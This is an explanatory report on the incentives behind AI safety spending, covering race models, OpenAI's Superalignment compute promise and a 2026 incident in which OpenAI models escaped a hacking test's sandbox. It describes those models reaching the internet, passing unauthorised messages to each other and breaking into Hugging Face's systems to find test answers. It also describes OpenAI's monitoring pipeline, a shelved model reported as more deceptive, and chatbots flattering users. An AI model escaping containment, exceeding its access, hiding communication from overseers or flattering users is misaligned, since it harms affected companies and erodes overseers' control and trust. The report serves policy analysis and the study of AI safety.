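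The same training made chatbots less likely to insult users or explain how to commit a crime, so it protected companies' reputations as well as making their products more useful. Strauss and colleagues credit this kind of applied alignment work with helping Anthropic and OpenAI become prominent. OpenAI's 2022 paper on the method had about 13,000 citations by the time of their study.

Customer demand only partly explains the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers had developed the method before there was a large market for chatbots, and Christiano and colleagues published an influential paper on it in 2017. Demand from customers then gave companies a strong reason to refine the method and use it widely. RLHF is therefore a good example of how the market can put safety research to use, but weaker evidence that the market will pay for the original idea.

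Nor does demand support every part of this research equally. People can rate an answer about a hotel booking, but they may be unable to judge a long computer program or a scientific argument that they do not understand. Gathering enough ratings could also become too slow and expensive. Researchers have proposed several solutions:

- Another AI system rates the answers according to written principles. Companies already use this method.
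- Two AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge, who relies on each to expose the other's mistakes.
- A person works with several copies of an AI system to do better than the person could alone. A new system learns to imitate the team, and the process repeats.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that are ready to use, and to do less on debate and other ideas that might need years of work. Those ideas are meant for systems whose work people can no longer check. A large number of papers on human feedback can therefore hide a shortage of research on the hardest part of the problem.

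### When customers reward the wrong thing

Customers can also reward an AI system for telling them what they want to hear. Delaney and colleagues describe chatbots that claim to share a user's opinions and are more likely to repeat common misconceptions to users who seem less educated. Training from human feedback can encourage this if the people rating the answers like ones that agree with them. In Tsoy's formula, flattery is a mistake only if it costs the business money, and a flattered customer may come back more often.

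Some products are popular for the same reason they are harmful. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits against Character.ai, which makes AI companions, over claims that its bots were addictive and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Meta later allowed explicit romantic role-play with its bots. None of the company or university papers that Strauss and colleagues found on behavioural effects studied addiction or relationships with AI. *Brainrot* (2026) likewise argues that safety research overlooks addiction, as well as the loss of skills when people rely too much on AI. It says companies define good behaviour mainly as being helpful, harmless and truthful. A chatbot could meet all three standards in every conversation and still leave its user less able to work without it.

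Even customers who want a safe product may be unable to recognise one, because most businesses can't inspect an AI model and have to rely on what companies tell them and on outside assessments. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), which analysed 424 OpenAI web articles and 180 publications, found that the web articles grouped many different concerns under "safety". A customer who reads that a company takes safety seriously may not know whether this refers to offensive language, privacy or the risk of a catastrophe.

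Independent ratings can help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But a bad grade puts financial pressure on a company only if customers buy less from it, and a business choosing a chatbot may care more about price and accuracy.

Companies that design their own safety tests have a reason to write tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. According to Delaney and colleagues, paying an outside organisation to write the tests only partly solves this problem, because companies may prefer to hire testers who set easier ones. They suggest that governments and philanthropists should fund research on safety tests regardless of how much companies already do.

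## What a race between AI companies does to safety effort

Tsoy's model of customer demand has only one AI provider, so it leaves out the pressure that rival labs put on each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of that pressure. As Askell and colleagues explain, a company in this model that cuts its safety work to move faster gives its rivals a reason to do the same. The leader takes more risks when a competitor is close behind, and companies take more risks the more they dislike the idea of a rival winning. Each company decides only once in this model. Some newer models let companies react to each other, and others quantify the danger.

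### Three labs and one shared risk

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds two identical rivals to the imaginary lab described earlier. The race starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research for the whole race. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

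A lab that spends half its computing power on capability research finishes in 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter delays the finish only to about 22 months. The delay is short partly because research has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles the pace. Labs' computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches the difficult later stages.

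Danger comes from using a powerful model, and also from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

danger per month = (danger from use + danger from progress) × exp(−S).

With 5% of computing power going to safety, S grows by about 1.03 a year, so a year's learning multiplies the danger at every later stage by exp(−1.03), or about 0.36. Going slower gives a lab more time to learn before each stage but adds months of exposure to dangerous models. In Gan's main case, the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure.

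### Why each lab goes too fast

A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys everything that all three have at stake. A lab that speeds up adds to the danger for everyone but considers only its own losses, which are a third of the total.

The first lab to finish also has the best chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish at the same time wins the prize 55% of the time.

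Let V be the fall in total danger if all three labs take one month longer. If only one lab does so, the danger falls by V/3. The delay costs that lab 0.25% because profits arrive later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It will therefore accept the delay only if

V/3 > 0.25% + 2.5%, or V > 8.25%.

A rule that slows all three labs equally doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, and it takes everyone's losses into account. On that basis another month is worthwhile whenever V is above 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower. Gan's results show how much this matters:

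| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A lottery decides who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common limit on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common limit that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common limit is whatever research share is best for the three labs' joint profits. It ignores the harm to everyone else.

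Replacing the race for the prize with a lottery closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. But the race and labs' failure to count all the danger they create reinforce each other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gap. If labs first had to count all that danger, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the prize would then close only the last 39% of the gap.

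One cautious lab cannot achieve much alone. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would not last, because each would gain by breaking it. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race unchanged.

### What a larger safety share achieves

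Gan again assumes that extra computing power speeds up safety learning only modestly. With y as the speed of learning and s as the safety share, the rule is:

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05).

When safety gets the usual 5% of computing power, y is 1. Raising the share to 25% gives safety five times the computing power, but the square root of 5 is only about 2.24, so y is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.24, or about 1.6. A year of learning then leaves 19% of the danger instead of 36%.

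Gan worked out what happens if every lab has to adopt a larger safety share:

| Safety share | Speed of learning | Capability research when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The extra safety research reduces the risk from 75.0% to 53.6%. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that the risk would fall to about 46% if labs stayed at their original speed. But greater safety makes speed less dangerous, so labs use some of the improvement to go faster.

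The speed limit that gives the 4.1% figure lowers risk far more than a larger safety budget does, but it almost stops capability research. Under the milder limit, which adds no more than a year, the risk is 47% with the safety share still at 5%, fairly close to the risk with the larger safety share and no limit.

The model also exaggerates how much labs can speed up, because it leaves out the money they earn from customers during the race. Labs that use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for capability research have none left to serve customers. Real labs need income from customers to pay for their chips.

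The model also doesn't show that competition makes labs cut safety research, because Gan sets the share of computing power that goes to safety and the labs choose only their speed. If labs could choose both, they would shift computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model.

### If labs published everything

According to Gan, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, this would slow the race as much as the common limit would. All the labs would finish together, so none could win the prize by working faster. Each lab's research would also make every lab's models more dangerous, so each lab would have to consider all the danger it added. Labs would therefore choose to devote an average of only 0.06% of their computing power to capability research.

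Bryan and Teodoridis described how inventors lose out when imitators copy their work. In Gan's model, this copying is useful because it removes the reward for rushing. But the effect depends on labs publishing everything immediately. A lab that waits a few months before publishing keeps a head start, and one that holds back its best research has a reason to race again. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the published findings too.

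Neither publishing safety findings nor letting outsiders check how much a lab spends on safety would have this effect. A lab could do both and still keep its capability research secret.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% risk again comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, as does the 18-month race. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing labs spend exactly 50% on capability research, so the model cannot be evidence that real labs would.

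Gan also reports a case in which racing carries a 25% risk, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common limit then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of the 69 in the main case. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 44% of the gap, compared with 65% in the main case.

Under some assumptions, no contest for the prize, however strong or weak, would make labs settle on 50%. This happens if:

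- the race takes less than about 13 months;
- the risk from racing is below about 11.8%;
- a year's pause at the start would leave a risk above about 49%, instead of the assumed 40%; or
- more than about 79% of the danger comes from using models, and the rest from training stronger ones.

In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5–10%, below the second limit. Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates, but it might not be.

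A short race is still dangerous, although the 50% figure no longer applies. If the contest is as strong as in the main case and the race would normally take 9 or 12 months, labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 77–79%. If safety knowledge doesn't grow over time, however, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not impose a delay.

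### More companies, more speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that each split limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely.

Gan reaches a similar result in a different way, by giving each new lab its own computing power. Two labs spend 11% on capability research and face a 53% risk. Three labs spend 50% and face a 75% risk, and four spend 95% and face an 81% risk. This calculation divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs. If each new lab instead adds danger of its own, the labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

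In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though each expects to be worse off for it. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions of dollars on it.

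The number of companies also determines whether giving them more resources improves safety. When there are only a few, extra computing power can make the outcome safer because they use some of it for safety, but when there are many, it makes a catastrophe more likely. Limiting access to chips could therefore reduce safety in an industry with only a few companies. A government project that put safety first might help, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful.

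The two models differ on how much one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a company can convince them that it will spend more on safety. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and if the prize is small enough, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up.

### When companies would slow down by themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability research so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a law requiring it.

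In this model, each company can develop its AI at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research can handle AI up to a certain level, which rises at a constant speed g. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below that level, but if either exceeds it, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. Companies that pace themselves develop AI at speed g, in step with the safe level, while companies that race develop it at speed 1.

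Three things determine the outcome. One is how fast a company's profits grow with its own capability, α. Another is how fast they shrink as its rival's capability grows, β. The last is the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single rate:

| Danger of racing | What the companies can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
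| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Suppose that α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the danger is 0.9. Two companies that start level would each earn 0.40 if both paced and 0.34 if both raced. Each would rather pace if it expected the other to do the same, but they may race anyway because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rival.

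Faster safety research helps here because it lowers both limits. A company that paces itself in Fudenberg and Koh's model can grow as fast as safety research allows, so it gives up less growth when that research speeds up. Gan finds that more productive safety research makes labs race harder, but labs in that model have no safe speed, and the research makes every speed less dangerous, including the fastest.

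Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A company may have a stronger model in-house than the one it sells, and its rival can't respond until it finds out. In the example above, suppose the danger stays at 0.9 however far the companies go beyond the safe level. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's equation then shows that cheating is profitable once a company can hide its progress long enough to build a lead that raises its profits by about a third. If the danger of racing is above the upper limit, the companies can pace themselves however long progress stays hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside the labs and report on unreleased models.

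Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater danger doesn't encourage restraint. In Tan's model, a company decides whether to release a powerful AI before its rival does. A disaster would hurt the company just as much if the rival's AI caused it, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice between releasing and waiting. A worse disaster only increases the range of situations in which companies release despite expecting a loss. Tan proposes making the company that releases the AI pay for the harm, or making the winner share the prize.

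These models differ mainly in whether one company's restraint makes the world safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can, because the rival may slow down too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep going.

### An experiment with a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race between AI companies. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a technology company competing against one other person.

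In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

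Even when the risk of a setback could reach 90%, players had a strong incentive to make an occasional unsafe choice. If both players chose safely for nine rounds, each would earn 59 points. If one of them instead made a single unsafe choice, that player would win the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback, for an average of about 99 points. But if both players always chose unsafely, they would average about 7 points each.

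Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%. They did not:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% group differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. However, the researchers added the 10% group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the researchers found no clear difference between the groups. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

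The rival's behaviour better predicted whether a player would choose unsafely. The odds were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player had chosen unsafely, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafely again. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against treating the results as proof of causation.

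Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself makes people less careful. The setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment does suggest that people copy a careless competitor, and that making carelessness worse for them personally may not be enough to stop them.

### Changing what the companies want to do

Askell and colleagues agree that competition can push companies into neglecting safety, but reply that governments, customers and the companies themselves can change the rewards in the race. A company decides whether to be careful by comparing what it expects to gain from each choice, given how likely its rivals are to be careful.

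Suppose that two companies face the following profits, in billions of dollars (the numbers are inventions):

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 12 | 4 |

Each company earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and earn 4 each. They would have earned 10 each if both had been careful.

Now suppose a regulator fines any company that cuts corners $3 billion. The profits in the bottom row fall to 9 and 1. Being careful is now the better choice if the rival is careful too. If p is the probability that it will be, caution pays when

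10p > 9p + 1 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be above 50%. If some customers also stay loyal to a careful company, so that it earns 1 instead of 0 when its rival cuts corners, caution pays at any p above zero. A fairly small change in the rewards can therefore turn a race that nobody can escape into a question of whether companies trust each other.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate: it trusts others to cooperate, it expects a large benefit if everyone does, it loses little if it cooperates and others don't, it gains little by not cooperating when others do, and it would suffer badly if nobody cooperated. In practice, companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and punish a rival that breaks it.

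Companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. For example, they could share research on safety problems or agree on common tests. They could gradually give outsiders more access to their work, so that no company takes a large risk before the others have shown good faith. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

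Agreements between AI companies to slow down may conflict with competition law, which exists to stop companies from colluding against their customers. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish a joint limit on research from an agreement on prices, but does not assume the limit would be harmless.

Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone lets each of them be more careful without falling behind. Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary agreements work better when a regulator backs them. American nuclear power companies set up an organisation to inspect each other's plants, and it is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care, a similar scheme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator, which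 can monitor it and impose real penalties.

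## OpenAI's safety spending from its 2023 promise to the 2026 Hugging Face breach

Public promises and embarrassing accidents can both push a company to spend more on safety, and OpenAI has had both. In July 2023 it promised a large amount of computing power for alignment research and reportedly delivered little of it. In July 2026 its models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI tightened its safety measures within weeks, but most of the new spending it has described is for monitoring and security, and it has not said how much extra research it is paying for.

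### The 20% promise

OpenAI made its promise when it set up the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people being able to judge an AI system's work, and OpenAI did not expect them to remain able to. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do the research.

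The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. It said the new team's work would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

The wording promised less than many readers may have thought. "Secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so it would not grow with the company. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and it expected "many teams" to contribute. The promise included no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said nobody ever explained whether the team would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

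An example with invented numbers shows how much the wording matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, then used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. Taken literally, the promise covered a fifth of the 100 units already secured, which is 20 units, or 1.3% of the total. Someone who took it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would expect 300 units.

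Even the smaller amount could have supported a lot of research by 2023 standards. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for more between reviews, executives routinely refused. The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

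The team still produced some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a system smarter than themselves. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Most sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then rehired him after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. But one source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

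Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left by August.

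Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They said it would emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. OpenAI also said it had moved the researchers into its main research division so they would no longer be isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in the move but thought critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority.

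The evidence that OpenAI fell far short is fairly strong, since several people gave Kahn the same account and Leike publicly described part of it. But the evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It also does not prove that the company strictly broke its promise, because more than three of the four years remained when OpenAI disbanded the team, and under the promise's wording OpenAI could have left most of the spending until the end.

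In February 2026, OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, which some later reports make sound like a second team of this kind. Platformer first reported the closure in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and the company confirmed that it had given the staff other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). OpenAI had described the team's purpose as keeping its AI systems safe and aligned with human values. But the team had only seven people, and OpenAI had created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so closing it probably did little to reduce technical research.

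### What would have made the promise enforceable

OpenAI benefited from the promise immediately, because the announcement attracted attention and invited machine-learning experts to apply for jobs on the team. The sacrifices came later, each time executives had to choose between giving chips to the team and giving them to other projects, and nothing in the promise stopped them from choosing the other projects.

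A stronger promise would have settled several points in advance:

| Question left open | A term that outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| How much computing power? | A published number of chip-hours |
| When? | A minimum amount for each quarter |
| Who controls it? | A reserved budget that the team can use without executives' approval |
| Did the company deliver it? | Regular totals, checked by an outside auditor |
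| What happens if it doesn't? | A penalty larger than the profit from using the chips elsewhere |

The last term matters most. If the promised chips could earn $50 million from customers in a quarter, a $10 million fine would not persuade the company to keep them in research. A company could make itself liable by signing a contract with an outside body, or by putting the promise in its financial statements, as Dean and Larsen suggest for figures on computing power.

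Employees also need to be free to report a broken promise. People leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman apologised in May 2024 and said that OpenAI had never used this power and would change the agreements. Until then, the people who knew most about the team's budget could have lost a lot of money by talking about it.

### The Hugging Face breach

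Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way to get online and then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says no human directed this and calls it a "warning shot".

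The models obtained some private data from Hugging Face and administrator access to one of OpenAI's research systems. They also got into accounts on four other online services. OpenAI found no effect on its products or customer data.

OpenAI already had tools that could have limited the damage. It had AI systems monitoring much of its training and many of its staff's coding agents, but not these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

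An internal team had already noticed in late May that models were passing messages to each other and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had therefore paid for safety tools that it did not use everywhere, and it had not acted on the signs of danger it saw.

### What OpenAI changed

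OpenAI announced most of its new measures within six weeks of disclosing the breach, and others followed in the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Size or duration |
|---|---|---|
| 21–29 July | Stricter controls on research systems, and an investigation with outside help | An estimated $4–15 million in computing costs for the investigation |
| 7 August | Pause in work on a new model, Astra, wherever it did not meet stricter security rules | Varied by project |
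| 18 August | Announcement of a pause in some training, with the largest planned run still on hold | Two weeks for the pause |
| 18 August | Announcement of much wider monitoring | About 20% of the computing power being monitored |
| 20 September | Second training pause | Until 1 October |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | OpenAI released a successor in November |
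| 28 September | First guidelines for safety cases | No cost given |
| 18 November | Separate safety rules for research, staff use and public release | A system to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds |

The outside investigators were the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. CrowdStrike helped check what had happened on the networks, and OpenAI (2026) agreed that METR and Redwood would publish their own findings on the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's full report. AI executives had been pressing OpenAI for more detail since July, according to Fortune (2026).

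The training pauses were limited. The August pause applied to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Other research and product work continued. The September pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the September pause was the company's second in three months.

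OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a newspaper report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls this one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour.

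A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases, with the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without internet access, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

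### Monitoring and security

These measures all cost OpenAI money, but only some of it paid for research. For monitoring, simple detectors check a model's internal activity for every word or part of a word it produces. If they find something suspicious, more powerful AI systems examine what the model did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should then stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

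OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring requires extra compute equal to roughly 20% "of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. The increase in OpenAI's total compute depends on how much of it the system monitors. If the monitored work used 30% of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 6% to the total. Constantin described the extra compute as "a fifth of the machine", which could suggest that a fifth of OpenAI's chips now do safety work, but the estimate is a fraction of monitored inference only.

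This figure matches the 2023 promise only by coincidence. That promise was for research on controlling future AI systems, while the 20% in 2026 pays for monitoring current ones. Monitoring can help researchers by showing them how models misbehave in practice, but most of its cost recurs for as long as OpenAI runs the models.

OpenAI later extended monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra whenever the model uses tools such as a web browser, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the company does not plan to charge customers for the new monitoring.

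The estimated computing cost of the investigation was tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cited experts who put it at $4–15 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $15 million in a little over three hours. The estimate leaves out the costs of staff, outside advisers and rebuilding OpenAI's research systems, for which the company has given no figure.

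### Research on alignment

OpenAI has been much vaguer about research. On 18 August it said it was "continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research", which does not necessarily mean spending more. Its 26 August report says it moved staff to security, safety and alignment work and sped up its existing alignment training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports a shift of resources towards safety. None of these accounts gives a budget, headcount or share of computing power, so the August report contains no research commitment as specific as even the loose promise of 2023.

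The breach did lead to some research. OpenAI found that before the incident its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed in unauthorised messages to each other. This suggests that models are more likely to break rules when they keep working on a task they cannot finish. In response, OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for reporting that a task is impossible or for stopping safely. It is also training models to distrust instructions from other AI agents that lack the authority to give them.

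METR and Redwood did some of the research on the breach. Such work, like outside grants, could either add to what a company does or replace it.

### Revenue lost through delay

Delaying a model can be expensive for a company without funding any safety research. The GPT-6 Astra delay seems to have been short. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, on 3 September, less than four weeks after the 7 August pause. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers may have spent much of the same money a few weeks later.

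OpenAI says its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has not estimated the lost revenue. In September, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) attributes this to heavy use of Astra. While computing power was short, chips used for safety monitoring could have served paying customers instead.

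### Whether the breach caused the changes

OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 7 August it had concluded that Astra, a model that had no part in the breach, might be able to find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this ability would put Astra in the "Critical" category of the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy dating from 2023. According to Forlini, the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development of such a model.

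OpenAI might therefore have paused work on Astra even without an accident. The policy seems to have had more effect than the Superalignment promise, perhaps because the policy linked a described danger to a particular action. OpenAI still decided for itself whether a model had reached the threshold, and it began rewriting the policy that same month.

The breach is a more likely cause of the outside investigation and of the stricter controls that OpenAI imposed in July, before it had the Astra results. It probably also made the later measures broader and faster. But by the end of September OpenAI faced other influences, including the White House Accord, so it is harder to attribute the autumn measures to the breach.

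### Accidents as an incentive

People who expect accidents to improve safety can cite OpenAI's quick response. OpenAI had the monitoring technology before July but used it only on the work it considered riskiest. Six weeks after the breach, it required monitoring for all training and tests in which its strongest models used tools. The accident corrected a mistaken belief about what the models could do, which a promise of funding could not have done.

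The breach also threatened OpenAI, since the models had gained control of one of its research systems. Better monitoring and security protect the company directly, but the Superalignment team's research might have taken years to produce useful results, and OpenAI planned to share it widely. The breach therefore mainly increased spending on safety work that a company already has good reason to fund.

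An accident also draws attention to problems that resemble it. OpenAI's new training covers impossible tasks, unauthorised messages and long projects because those contributed to the breach. The company accepts that future incidents may be different and says it wants more general methods. But the breach gave it little new reason to study how people could check the work of systems much smarter than themselves. Even the new monitoring relies partly on models' written reasoning. Forlini notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real motives.

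Outside penalties were weak. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences against such attacks. OpenAI's July and August posts about the breach do not mention agreeing to this. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins described OpenAI's initial announcement as publicity first and an apology second. If an accident advertises how capable a company's models are, it may help the company's reputation as well as damage it.

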